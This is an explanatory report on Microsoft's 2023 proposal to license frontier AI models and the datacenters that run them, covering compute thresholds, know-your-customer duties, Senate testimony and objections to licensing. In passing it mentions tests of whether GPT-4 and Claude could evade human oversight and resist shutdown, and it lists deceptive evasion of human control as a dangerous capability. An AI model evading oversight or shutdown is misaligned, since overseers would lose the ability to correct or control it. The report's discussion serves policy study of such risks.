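# Microsoft's 2023 Proposal to License AI Models and Datacenters

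## What Microsoft proposed in 2023 and the ideas it drew on

In May 2023 Microsoft called on governments to require one license for companies that develop or deploy the most powerful AI models and another for companies that operate the datacenters running them. The developer would have to notify a regulator before large training runs, assess the model's risks and test it before release. The datacenter operator would have to secure its facility, know who its customers were in sensitive cases, and be able to step in if an AI system running infrastructure such as a power grid went wrong. A new government agency would oversee the licenses, while existing agencies and courts would keep applying existing law to products built on the models. The plan appears in Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a white paper with a foreword by Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president. Smith presented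 a revised version to a US Senate subcommittee that September in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023).

Microsoft proposed licenses only for what it called highly capable models, the small number of general-purpose models at or near the frontier of the technology, so most AI would not have needed one. Its usual example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Microsoft left it to governments and developers to work out the exact threshold.

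### Models, weights and compute

GPT-4 is a foundation model, a model trained on a very large and varied body of data so that it can handle many tasks. Developers previously built a separate, smaller model for each task, such as translation, using examples that people had labeled by hand.

Training is the process that creates a model. The UK edition of Microsoft's *Governing AI* illustrates it with a program that learns to recognize cats. The program works through many pictures, each labeled as containing a cat or not, and adjusts itself until it can sort new pictures correctly. A foundation model likewise adjusts itself to its data, which may include billions of pages of text. These adjustments change the model's weights, the numbers that determine which output it produces for a given input.

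Weights matter to a regulator because they are easy to copy, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without going through its developer. Microsoft called the weights of highly capable models the "crown jewels" and warned that moving them from one country to another was "currently trivial." A license in one country would therefore achieve little if the same weights were running freely in another. Microsoft made international cooperation one of the three goals of its licensing plan. The other two were safety and security, and a steady flow of information between license holders and their regulator.

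Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Developers measure training compute by the total number of arithmetic operations. For a sense of scale, the supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI near Des Moines, Iowa, had, by Microsoft's account, more than 285,000 processor cores and more than 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that perform the many simultaneous calculations involved in training. Few organizations can assemble such a machine, and it is hard to hide, so Microsoft described AI datacenters as an effective control point for regulation. It also suggested training compute as a first test of which models should need a license, which it acknowledged was imperfect.

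After training a model, a company deploys it by making it available for use. OpenAI developed GPT-4 on specialized infrastructure in one complex, but the model ran in datacenters in several countries. Those datacenters also needed large numbers of GPUs and fast networks, though not the same highly specialized equipment. A regulator that watched only the training site would miss most of the places where the model runs, which helps explain why Microsoft wanted its proposed datacenter license to cover both kinds of site.

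Many of these datacenters belong to cloud providers, companies that rent out computing over the internet. Microsoft, through its Azure service, is one of the largest. A business can use GPT-4 without owning any of the hardware by connecting its own program to the model through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests to the model and returns its answers. With the Azure OpenAI Service, the model stays on Microsoft's machines. The cloud provider therefore stands between a model and many of its users, much as a bank stands between its customers and the payment system.

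### What Microsoft took from banking

Microsoft drew that comparison itself. Banks have a duty to "know your customer," or KYC. A bank verifies that whoever opens an account is who they claim to be. It then builds a risk profile, a judgment about how likely the customer is to misuse the account. From then on it monitors transactions for suspicious activity, such as a small shop that starts receiving large transfers from abroad. Smith told the Senate that the purpose is to reduce the risk that banks unwittingly help criminals, and to let the authorities find money launderers and those who finance terrorism.

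In a datacenter, the customer renting computing power takes the place of the account holder, and a suspicious use of compute takes the place of a suspicious transfer. In one version Microsoft floated, a datacenter operator would report any use of compute large enough to look like a major training run, and the regulator could then check whether the developer had its license. By September, Smith had a closer precedent in leading cloud companies, which already looked for hostile actors among their users, disabled their accounts and screened new accounts for signs of fraud. That practice makes the idea more technically plausible, but it doesn't show how well screening would catch a customer who is careful to look ordinary.

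Microsoft then extended KYC into what it called KY3C: know your cloud, know your customer, know your content. Only the customer duty closely resembles what a bank does. The cloud duty would instead require the model developer to vet its supplier, by using only a licensed datacenter. The content duty is owed to the public, who should be able to tell from a label or other mark that AI produced a video or recording. These are separate rules for different parties, though the shared name makes them sound like one principle. The cloud duty matters most to the licensing plan, because under it an unlicensed datacenter could not lawfully host a highly capable model.

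Microsoft also drew on fields other than banking. It compared the datacenter license to the regulation of telecommunications networks and critical infrastructure, and it took the idea of a "safety brake" for AI from elevators, trains and school buses.

### A rule for each layer of the technology

Microsoft linked these borrowed ideas with an argument about where the law should apply in the technology stack, the layers of hardware and software that a service needs to run. It divided the stack for foundation models into five layers and grouped them into three for regulation. It argued that each group should have its own rules, because different companies control different layers and can prevent different kinds of harm.

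| Layer | What it contains | Rule Microsoft proposed | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Programs that put a model's output to work, such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot | Existing law, applied to AI | Existing agencies and courts |
| Models | Trained models such as GPT-4, and the APIs that connect applications to them | Safety and security requirements before release, then a license to deploy for permitted uses in a licensed datacenter, with monitoring afterward | A new regulator |
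| Infrastructure | AI datacenters, and the software that speeds up training and deployment | A license that depends on security, export control compliance and safety protocols | A new regulator |

At the application layer, Microsoft thought most of the necessary law already existed. A bank may not refuse someone a mortgage because of race or gender, for example, whether or not it uses AI. But Microsoft thought agencies lacked expertise. The Food and Drug Administration would need people who could evaluate the use of AI in clinical trials, and the Federal Aviation Administration would need people who could evaluate its use in aircraft design. Microsoft added that a model's effects on particular people often can't be tested until someone has built it into a specific product.

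Although harm depends heavily on the application, Microsoft made two claims to justify licensing highly capable models themselves. First, it said that nobody could fully predict what these models would be able to do. Some abilities appeared only as developers made the models larger, and Microsoft conceded that, despite rigorous testing, it had sometimes discovered the limits of what a model could do only through controlled releases to users. Second, it said that some people would use AI as a weapon and others would underestimate the safety problems. Existing law mostly deals with particular uses, but a model can have a dangerous capability before anyone has used it, and a lawsuit is of limited help once people who would misuse the model have its weights. Microsoft also thought that the companies at the frontier had kept to high standards so far, but that society should not depend on their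 self-restraint.

How much of the plan a reader accepts depends largely on that first claim. If developers could reliably tell in advance what a model can do, rules for specific uses would cover more of the risk and a license would add less protection.

In his September testimony, Smith reduced the number of layers to three and called the lowest one the cloud infrastructure layer. He also said more explicitly that the plan left out most AI models in use. These did a single job, such as translating text or finding patterns in images, and Smith thought they did not need new legislation.

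### The blueprint's five points

Licensing was one part of a broader program. Microsoft organized the blueprint around five recommendations:

1. Governments should build on existing safety frameworks, starting with the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released four months earlier.
2. The law should require safety brakes, a built-in means of detecting unintended behavior and disengaging the system, for AI that controls critical infrastructure.
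3. Legal duties should follow the layers of the technology stack.
4. Companies and governments should make AI more transparent and widen access to it for academic and nonprofit researchers.
5. Governments and companies should work together to use AI against the social problems that new technology brings.

The third point, on the technology stack, proposes both licenses and the new regulator. The second, on safety brakes, adds another reason to license datacenters. AI systems that control designated critical infrastructure could run only in licensed datacenters, so that the datacenter's operator could intervene if the brake in the application failed. Microsoft said the datacenter did not have to belong to a large cloud provider like itself, and that an electricity company could build its own and apply for a license.

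Microsoft suggested that the US government use its purchasing power by requiring suppliers of critical AI systems to attest that they followed the NIST framework. This needed only an executive order. The licenses were by far the most ambitious part of the document, because they needed new law and probably a new agency.

### From May to September 2023

A week before Microsoft released its blueprint, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the Senate and called for a licensing regime for the most capable models. Microsoft, a business partner of OpenAI that ran OpenAI's models on its infrastructure, endorsed Altman's call by name. Smith presented the blueprint at an event in Washington on May 25. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* reported that the blueprint's five points included licensing for powerful foundation models.

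On July 21 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. According to Smith's later summary, they covered testing before release, sharing information about risks, cybersecurity, and tools to identify AI-generated content. The summary doesn't include licensing or KYC, but Microsoft added both in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), which endorsed all of the White House commitments and announced several more. The detailed list, dated July 19, has fourteen items. In the eighth, Microsoft promised to support the development of a licensing regime for highly capable models, with requirements for both model developers and datacenter providers. In the ninth, it promised to support an expanded KYC for AI services.

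On licensing and KYC, Microsoft's July list mainly promised support for rules that governments had yet to write. Other items committed the company to act itself, such as by publishing an annual transparency report or writing a safety plan before it began training a highly capable model. The list repeats much of the May text almost word for word and confirms that Microsoft still backed the whole plan two months later, but it did not put the company under the duties that a license would bring.

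On September 8, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, released an outline for an AI law that included licensing under an independent oversight body. Smith testified before the subcommittee four days later, calling the framework "a strong and positive step" and presenting Microsoft's ideas as ways to fill in the details. The two plans overlap considerably, but this does not establish that the senators got the idea from Microsoft, since Altman had proposed licensing to Congress before the blueprint existed.

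### Editions for other countries

Microsoft also rewrote the blueprint for governments outside the United States. *India's AI Opportunity* (Smith, 2023) introduced an edition for India on August 23, and *Advancing AI governance in Japan* (Microsoft, 2023) announced one for Japan on October 5. Editions for the UK and Canada followed, and Microsoft's requests were not the same in all of them.

The Indian and Japanese editions of Microsoft's *Governing AI* stay close to the original. In the Indian edition, Microsoft still asked for a license for highly capable models, a new regulator, and licensed infrastructure for AI that controls critical systems. The Japanese edition contains the entire plan, including the reporting of large uses of compute. In both, Microsoft added a proposal for mutual recognition, under which a system that one country had certified as safe could qualify as safe in another.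 The precedent was the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose common standards allow an airplane to fly from Delhi or Tokyo to New York without a refit.

The UK edition is softer on licensing. In the May original, Microsoft wrote that the model layer would require "new regulations and licensing," but in the matching sentence of the UK edition it wrote only of "new regulations." Microsoft kept the idea but stopped arguing for it at length. The chart on the preceding page still showed both licenses, and AI that controls critical infrastructure would still have to run in licensed datacenters. Microsoft probably made the change because the British government preferred to work through its existing sector regulators, an approach the company praised in the same passage.

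Microsoft's *AI in Canada* has the same chart and the same milder sentence, but it returns to licensing a few pages later. It proposes making licensing for highly capable models, along with obligations for AI infrastructure, a key element of a voluntary G7 code, which the signatories would then write into their national systems. Canada's AI bill, then before Parliament, did not expressly require KYC, but Microsoft argued that KYC would be key to meeting the bill's obligations.

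## The license to release a highly capable model

The model license would have placed a heavier burden on developers such as OpenAI than any other part of the plan, but Microsoft described it in about three pages of the May blueprint. It would have applied from the planning of a large training run through the months after release. When Smith spoke to the Senate in September, he narrowed the license in one respect, widened it in another, and conceded that it was hard to say which models should need one.

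### What a developer would have to do

Microsoft expected a developer's first duty to be notifying the regulator before a large training run. The regulator would then know who was building a powerful model while there was still time to ask questions. Microsoft did not say how much notice a developer should give, or whether the regulator could stop the run.

The developer would also assess the model's risks, looking especially for "dangerous or breakthrough capabilities." Microsoft wanted people to understand any breakthrough, even a harmless one, before going further. It did not list dangerous capabilities, but two months later Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave examples in *Frontier AI Regulation*: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, enabling catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human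 control through deception. Their paper makes a more detailed case for regulating such models than the blueprint does, but not a wholly independent one, since its 24 authors include Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, or endorsement by an author's employer.

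Before release, experts inside and outside the company would test the model extensively. An outside nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, had already tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down, and had concluded that neither model was capable enough. Microsoft also wanted "multiple checkpoints along the way" but did not define them. Presumably the developer would have to stop at each one and evaluate the model before continuing.

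The results would determine how the developer could release the model. Microsoft wanted the controls to reflect the assessed risk and how well users, regulators and others could manage the remaining risk. A developer might therefore be allowed to offer a model to vetted laboratories but not to the general public. Anderljung and colleagues described a similar range, from unrestricted release to no release, with added safeguards in between.

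After release, monitoring would show whether the safeguards worked and whether the model remained under human control. Anderljung and colleagues also proposed that developers repeat the risk assessment if they learned something significant about a model's capabilities, since new techniques can make a model more capable after release. Altman had told Congress that the licensing agency should be able to revoke licenses, as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts, but Microsoft's list of requirements does not mention revocation.

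Most of these duties serve safety and security, the first of Microsoft's three goals for the license. Advance notice and monitoring also serve the second goal, keeping the regulator informed. The third goal, international cooperation, would depend on whether other countries trusted the tests.

Microsoft wanted developers to give notice, assess the risks, and test the model, but it did not say which findings should lead the regulator to refuse a license, even if the tests showed that the model helped people make a dangerous pathogen. Anyone drafting the law would have had to set that standard, and it may well have been the hardest part to write.

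### Development or deployment

In the text of the blueprint, Microsoft described a license "to develop or deploy" a highly capable model. But in its chart of the technology stack, it proposed only to "license deployment" of models and covered training under the license for datacenters. The May version therefore left it unclear whether a developer would need its own permission to start training.

According to the official transcript of the September hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked whether the government would license the training of a model, the sale of access to it, or its purchase and use. Smith replied that the answer might vary, but that it should "mostly" be a license to deploy. For training, he suggested that a developer might have to tell an independent authority when a run began, depending on its goal, and when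 it ended. The authority could then follow the work without necessarily having to approve it.

| Issue | May blueprint | September testimony |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a license | Development or deployment in the text, deployment in the chart | Mostly deployment |
| Training runs | Advance notice of large runs | Possible advance notice (written); disclosure at the start and end (spoken) |
| High-risk applications | Existing law | Existing law (written); a license for the riskiest (spoken) |
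| Open-source models | No mention alongside the license | An issue for Congress to consider |

The written testimony is also more tentative than the blueprint. In May, Microsoft called monitoring after release "essential." In September, Smith wrote that it "may also help," and he described most of the other requirements as things a license "may" require.

But Smith went further on applications in person than Microsoft had in May. He told Senator Blumenthal that the riskiest applications, as well as frontier models, should need a license before release. His written testimony for the same day still left applications to existing law. He may have been accommodating the senators' framework, which covered both models and high-risk uses of AI.

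A license to develop a model would let a regulator stop a dangerous one before anyone had created it. If only deployment required a license, the developer would already hold the weights, which someone could steal, and could use the model internally without releasing it. Disclosure would alert the regulator but would not by itself give it the power to intervene. Anderljung and colleagues left both kinds of license open, suggesting that governments might license the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier AI.

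William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the same hearing that governments could regulate the use of a model effectively but would struggle to regulate its creation, because people who couldn't build models in the United States would build them elsewhere. His argument favors the narrower license. Nvidia had an interest in it, since it sells the chips that developers use for training, but the argument still has some force. A company that trained its model abroad would need a deployment license to offer it to Americans, so it would gain less by leaving.

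However, a license that came only after training could raise a legal problem in the United States. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that the First Amendment may give a model's algorithms or outputs some protection but does not rule out regulation, and that due process would require the government to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. If a regulator could refuse only finished models, the company would often have already spent a great deal on the model being refused. Checkpoints during training would at least give the company some warning.

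### The comparison with aircraft

Ossoff then asked whether Microsoft would need a license to build a GPT model into Office, or whether GPT would need one before OpenAI could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was more the latter, and compared the model to an airplane. Before Boeing can sell a new plane to United Airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that it is safe. A regulator could likewise certify a future "GPT-12" before its release. To keep the government from slowing everything down, Smith wanted to combine national regulation with common industry standards and international coordination, as civil aviation had done since the 1940s.

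This is a good answer to Ossoff's question. The company that made the model would have to show that the model is safe, so the thousands of businesses that build on it would not each have to repeat the work. Those businesses would still have duties, just as United has to fly a certified plane safely.

The comparison is weaker for what the regulator would certify. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examined the related idea of governments approving frontier models somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, and found a poor fit in several areas. One is that the product is hard to define. A developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval, and the regulator would have to decide when it had become a different model. Another is that the harms are so uncertain that nobody can put reliable probabilities on them. The FAA can test whether a passenger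 plane carries people safely from one place to another, but a general-purpose model has no comparably definite set of uses to test.

Aircraft are also much harder to copy than models. If a fault appears, regulators can ground every plane of the same type, and a developer can similarly withdraw a model that customers reach through an API. But once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall every copy. The regulator would therefore have to get the decision on an open model right the first time, which would be difficult because a model's limits sometimes become clear only after release.

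Blumenthal brought up Boeing's 737 MAX to argue that other countries will follow American regulators. After the plane crashed, he said, airlines around the world looked to the United States to approve the redesign. The case also shows that a license doesn't guarantee safety, because the FAA had certified the original design.

### Compute or capability

Smith had not answered Ossoff's earlier question about whether the law should cover whichever models are the most powerful at the time or every model above a fixed level of capability.

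In May, Microsoft had proposed to start with a threshold based on training compute and replace it with one based on capability "in short order." Compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training begins and regulators can compare it across companies. But Microsoft thought a compute threshold was unlikely to last, because better algorithms and new designs would let developers get more from the same compute. Its preferred capability test would cover high ability in areas important to safety and security, as well as breakthroughs that people did not yet understand.

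US policymakers later settled on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, first in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and then in the AI Diffusion Framework, a short-lived federal rule that used it to identify "controlled models." *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) contrasts this threshold with the one in the European Union's AI Act, which is ten times lower at 10²⁵. None of these rules was the license Microsoft had proposed, but they show how well a compute threshold would have held up.

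The compute threshold held up badly. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The disclosure came with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), quotes Anthropic as adding that many of the models used "considerably less." It also relays a clarification that the figure includes post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to carry out tasks.

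A license based only on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed most of that year's Claude models. It might still have caught the largest ones, since Anthropic said only that "most" fell below the threshold, and a commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that its most powerful models had exceeded it. The evidence also comes from a single company, which believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. Even so, Microsoft was right about how a compute threshold would fail.

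A fixed compute threshold is hard to defend because algorithms improve so quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to create today would take only 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI law, and that since June 2026 it had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He acknowledged that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He also wanted regulators to consider what models could do and how fast AI was accelerating research, not only the size of one training run.

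A lower threshold could require licenses for many models. Kumar and Manning estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, which is more than the "small number" that Microsoft wanted to license. The research group Epoch AI similarly concluded that under any fixed threshold, regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. A regulator would have to raise the threshold as training runs grow in order to cover only the leaders, but lower it as algorithms improve in order to keep covering the same dangerous capability. Ossoff had described this choice, and compute alone can't settle it. Anthropic's proposal avoids part of the problem by applying the lower threshold only to large developers.

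A capability threshold would address the danger more directly, but nobody can test a model before it exists, so capability cannot determine which developers must give advance notice of a training run. The tests are also hard to define. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that turning a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities" into a working rule is not self-evident or value-neutral, and in some cases may not be technically feasible. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of frontier AI was not precise enough for a regulation.

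Using both compute and capability, at different stages, would probably work better. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute as a first filter. A model above the threshold would trigger notification and closer scrutiny, including tests and risk assessments, and the results would help determine what precautions the developer must take. Regulators would update the threshold and add other measures over time. Microsoft's license could use compute to determine who must report a training run and test results to determine who may release a model. In the blueprint, by contrast, capability would eventually have replaced compute as the threshold.

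More than three years later, developers were still debating what to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded that loss was an excellent research tool but had drawbacks as a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Pachocki's limits would be commitments by the companies rather than conditions of a license, but a regulator would face the same measurement problem.

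### Small and open models

A compute threshold at any practical level could miss a small model with one dangerous skill. Smith himself raised this problem, which he called a "conundrum." He told Ossoff that GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well, and that it was relatively easy to regulate because there were so few models like it. He contrasted it with a hypothetical open-source model, released by an academic, that does only four things well and needs fewer chips and less data. Smith said that model would need safeguards too if someone could use it to create the next virus to spread around the world.

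The example was plausible. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that the researchers predicted to be at least as deadly. Making a molecule is much harder than identifying one, but the system was specialized, not a highly capable general-purpose model.

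Smith answered that Microsoft was building safeguards into its datacenters so that customers could run open-source models there but not use them for such harm. These safeguards affect only people who use those datacenters. Ossoff pointed out that someone could load a lightweight model onto a device with no internet connection. Dally added that the parameters of most models, even very large ones, would fit on a large USB drive. Licensing the biggest models would do little to prevent misuse of a small one that someone had already downloaded.

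Anderljung and colleagues left models built for a narrow purpose, such as predicting how virulent a pathogen is, to laws aimed at that purpose. They argued that existing law should already forbid deliberately creating dangerous models of this kind, and that governments should urgently fill any gaps. But they counted a foundation model as frontier AI if someone could adapt it to cause severe harm in one field. Targeted law would apply if Smith's academic had built the model from scratch, but if the academic had adapted a large open model, the original developer should have considered that possibility in its tests.

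This approach is sensible, but it puts a heavier burden on developers of open models. Before publishing the weights, a developer would need to consider what others might later modify the model to do, which is harder to test than what it does now. In his written testimony, Smith asked Congress to consider how licensing would affect open-source models and to keep supporting open-source development, but he did not say how to reconcile that support with licensing.

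### Small developers and enforcement

Smith also warned against making licenses so difficult to get that only a few big companies could have one. The usual answer was to exempt developers of models below the frontier. Quartz (2023) quoted a post in which OpenAI's co-founders said companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits. When frontier training is very expensive, this exempts nearly all small developers. The protection weakens as costs fall, because a small company might then reach the threshold but be unable to afford outside experts and lengthy tests.

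Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued that licensing would do harm even if it worked. With only a few licensed developers, thousands of applications would depend on the same model, and one security flaw could affect them all. Employers might also screen applicants with the same model, so a person it rejected once would be rejected everywhere. Kapoor and Narayanan also suspected regulatory capture, in which companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

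Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection was that the license would be hard to enforce, because malicious developers could ignore it. The government could try to catch them by monitoring datacenters for large training runs, but the surveillance would have to expand as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to the same level of performance fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of mid-2023, needed 384 Nvidia chips for 60 days, which they estimated cost under $1 million. They concluded that licensing would delay access to any given level of capability by "a few years" at most.

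Anthropic's figures from 2026 support the prediction that powerful models would need less compute, though they don't show that anyone can now build one. Anthropic has exceptional researchers and resources, and Kaplan still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A delay of a few years might also be worthwhile if governments used it to prepare defenses before dangerous capabilities became widespread.

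Kapoor and Narayanan were also criticizing a more ambitious policy than the one Smith described to Ossoff. They had in mind an attempt to stop powerful models from spreading at all, as governments do with nuclear weapons. A company that sells a model to banks and hospitals can't easily ignore the law, and a license to deploy would at least make it test the model first. The license would do much less about a criminal group or a foreign developer that publishes its weights. The objections that licensing can't be enforced and that it shuts out small developers could both be true, because law-abiding small companies would pay the costs while others ignored the rules.

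*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a more recent version of the feasibility argument. It finds that governments can regulate the domestic use of AI, and in many cases already do, but that traditional regulation is weaker against development at the global frontier. Smith's move toward a deployment license fits this view fairly well. But the license would still cover a model before anyone had chosen a particular use for it, so it would not avoid the difficulty entirely.

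Stanford HAI recommended a lighter alternative, in which developers would report harmful incidents and outside auditors would check developers' claims under government oversight. The government could then learn about the risks without greatly enlarging its own staff. Stanford HAI also feared that a single powerful AI agency would duplicate or conflict with the work of existing ones. Smith had also told the senators that one agency could not handle everything, and Microsoft's proposal already included outside testing. Unlike a license, audits and incident reports cannot keep a model off the market until it passes its tests. Neither audits nor a model license would do much about a developer who trains a model without telling anyone, so Microsoft wanted a second license for the datacenters.

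## The license to run an AI datacenter

Microsoft wanted the datacenter license mainly so that a regulator could enforce the model license. A developer that ignored the law might hide its plans and code, but it would still need thousands of specialized chips to train a highly capable model, and somebody would have to house and power them. Few sites could do that in 2023. If their operators also needed licenses, the regulator could monitor those sites instead of trying to find every developer.

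Compute suits this purpose because advanced AI chips, unlike data or model weights, are expensive physical objects that only a few companies can make. Developers have also needed far more of them over time. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) reports that the compute used to train leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, which works out to a doubling about every five and a half months. The paper describes compute as a particularly important target for AI governance because it is feasible to govern.

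### What an operator would have to show

To get a license, an operator would have to meet technical requirements for cybersecurity, physical security, safety architecture and, "potentially," compliance with export controls. Microsoft did not set a standard for any of these, and the meaning of "safety architecture" is unclear. At the Senate hearing, Smith used the phrase to describe the filters around Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. A program called a classifier recognizes a dangerous request, such as how to blow up a school, and the system then stops the model from answering. Smith said Microsoft was building safety architecture into its datacenters as well. In the license, the phrase might have meant filters like these, the operator's ability to step in when an AI system controls infrastructure, or both.

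A licensed operator would also have continuing duties, mainly to protect the models it hosted from attack. Microsoft thought this would require the operator, the developer and the regulator to keep sharing threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers and their methods. For example, an operator that saw intruders probing one developer's servers could warn that developer and the regulator, and the regulator could alert other licensed sites. The operator is well placed to do this because it sees activity across the whole facility, while each developer sees only its own part.

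In September, Smith moved some of the continuing duties into the license itself and dropped export compliance from the list of conditions.

| Requirement | May blueprint | September testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, physical security, safety architecture | Condition of the license | Condition of the license |
| Export control compliance | Possible condition in the text, firm condition in the chart | Not listed as a condition; new export controls would work alongside the license |
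| Customer checks | Continuing duty in certain cases | Part of the license |
| Ability to apply a safety brake | Condition for hosting AI that controls critical infrastructure, and a continuing duty | Part of the license |
| Protection against attack | Continuing duty, with shared threat intelligence | Continuing duty to prove that the protection is in place |

Microsoft compared all this to the way governments regulate telecommunications network operators and critical infrastructure providers. Brookings doubts that telecommunications is a good model for AI. Governments license the use of the airwaves partly because the airwaves are scarce, but AI algorithms aren't scarce, since so many open-source models are freely available. This is a good objection to licensing models, but a weaker one to licensing datacenters, because few datacenters in 2023 were large enough to train a model like GPT-4.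 Microsoft was also comparing AI datacenters to network operators, not broadcasters. A government may reasonably set security rules for a telephone network because so many people depend on it, even if nothing about the network is scarce.

### Know your cloud

The plan would have given operators a commercial reason to get a license. The duty to "know your cloud" would confine highly capable models to licensed datacenters, so an operator without a license would lose every developer of such models that obeyed the law. Those developers were likely to be among its biggest customers. The two licenses would also support each other, since the developer would check the operator's license and the operator could help the regulator confirm the developer's.

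Smith told the Senate that an attacker could use a weakness in the cloud to corrupt how a model works, and that requiring developers to choose a licensed provider would reduce their exposure. The provider would have to prove its defenses to the regulator, so the developer would not have to inspect them itself.

But the duty pressures only operators that want law-abiding customers. A developer that avoided the licensing system would look for an operator that had also avoided it. To stop both, a government would need to outlaw running an unlicensed AI datacenter and have a way to find one. Microsoft did not discuss penalties for either license.

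The proposal also raised a concern about competition, because requiring every frontier developer to use a licensed cloud might drive them all to the largest cloud companies, including Microsoft. Microsoft replied that developers would still have several vendors to choose from, and that a developer, like an owner of critical infrastructure, could build or operate its own facility if it met the same technical standards.

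This concession was necessary, but it weakens the plan as a means of enforcement. If an independent operator reports a customer's large training runs, as Microsoft suggested, the report has some credibility. A developer that owns its datacenter would be reporting on itself, and would have a strong incentive to interpret the rules in its own favor. Some of the leading AI companies already ran their own datacenters, and others had exclusive partnerships with a cloud company that might be reluctant to report its most important customer. For these developers, the regulator would have to inspect the datacenters or require an outside audit.

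### Which datacenters would need a license

Microsoft was inconsistent about which datacenters would need a license. In its chart of the technology stack, the license covers the "training and deployment" of powerful models. In the text, it applies to datacenters used for "testing or deployment." Read literally, the text excludes a site that only trained models, such as the Iowa complex Microsoft had just described. "Testing" was probably a slip for "training," because the preceding paragraph refers to the datacenters on which models are "developed and deployed." Legislators would still have had to settle the question, because a thief could steal the weights from a training site before the model reached any other datacenter.

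The blueprint also doesn't say how large a datacenter must be to need a license. Five months later, President Biden's executive order on AI set a reporting threshold that could also be used for licensing. Companies had to report a computing cluster if its machines were in a single datacenter, had network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

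The Iowa system easily passes the network test. According to Microsoft, each of its GPU servers had a connection of 400 gigabits per second. To apply the speed test, one needs to know which chips it used, and the blueprint says only that there were more than 10,000 of the most advanced GPUs. Assume that there were exactly 10,000 and that they were Nvidia V100s, the company's leading datacenter chip when the system opened in March 2020. At the reduced precision commonly used for training, a V100 has a peak speed of about 125 trillion (1.25 × 10¹⁴) operations per second:

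10,000 chips × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second = 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

This is one-eightieth of the line. Newer chips would not have changed the result.

| Chip assumed | Peak speed of one chip (operations per second) | Speed of 10,000 chips | Share of the 10²⁰ line | Chips needed to reach the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 1.25 × 10¹⁸ | 1.25% | 800,000 |
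| Nvidia A100 | 3.12 × 10¹⁴ | 3.12 × 10¹⁸ | about 3% | about 320,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ | about 10% | about 101,000 |

The order did not specify what numerical precision to assume. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers used in the table, but even at the faster speed, 10,000 H100s would reach only about a fifth of the threshold.

A datacenter license with this threshold would therefore have exempted the facility that Microsoft gave as an example of what to license. The threshold measures speed, but a model's capabilities depend more on the total compute used to train it, and a slower cluster can reach the same total by running for longer. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 12 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for models, and about four months to perform 10²⁶, the American threshold. Real training runs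 achieve only part of the peak speed, so they might take two or three times as long, which is still practical for a large company.

The threshold would miss even more of the sites that only run models. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, and a company could spread copies over many ordinary-sized clusters, each holding a set of weights worth stealing.

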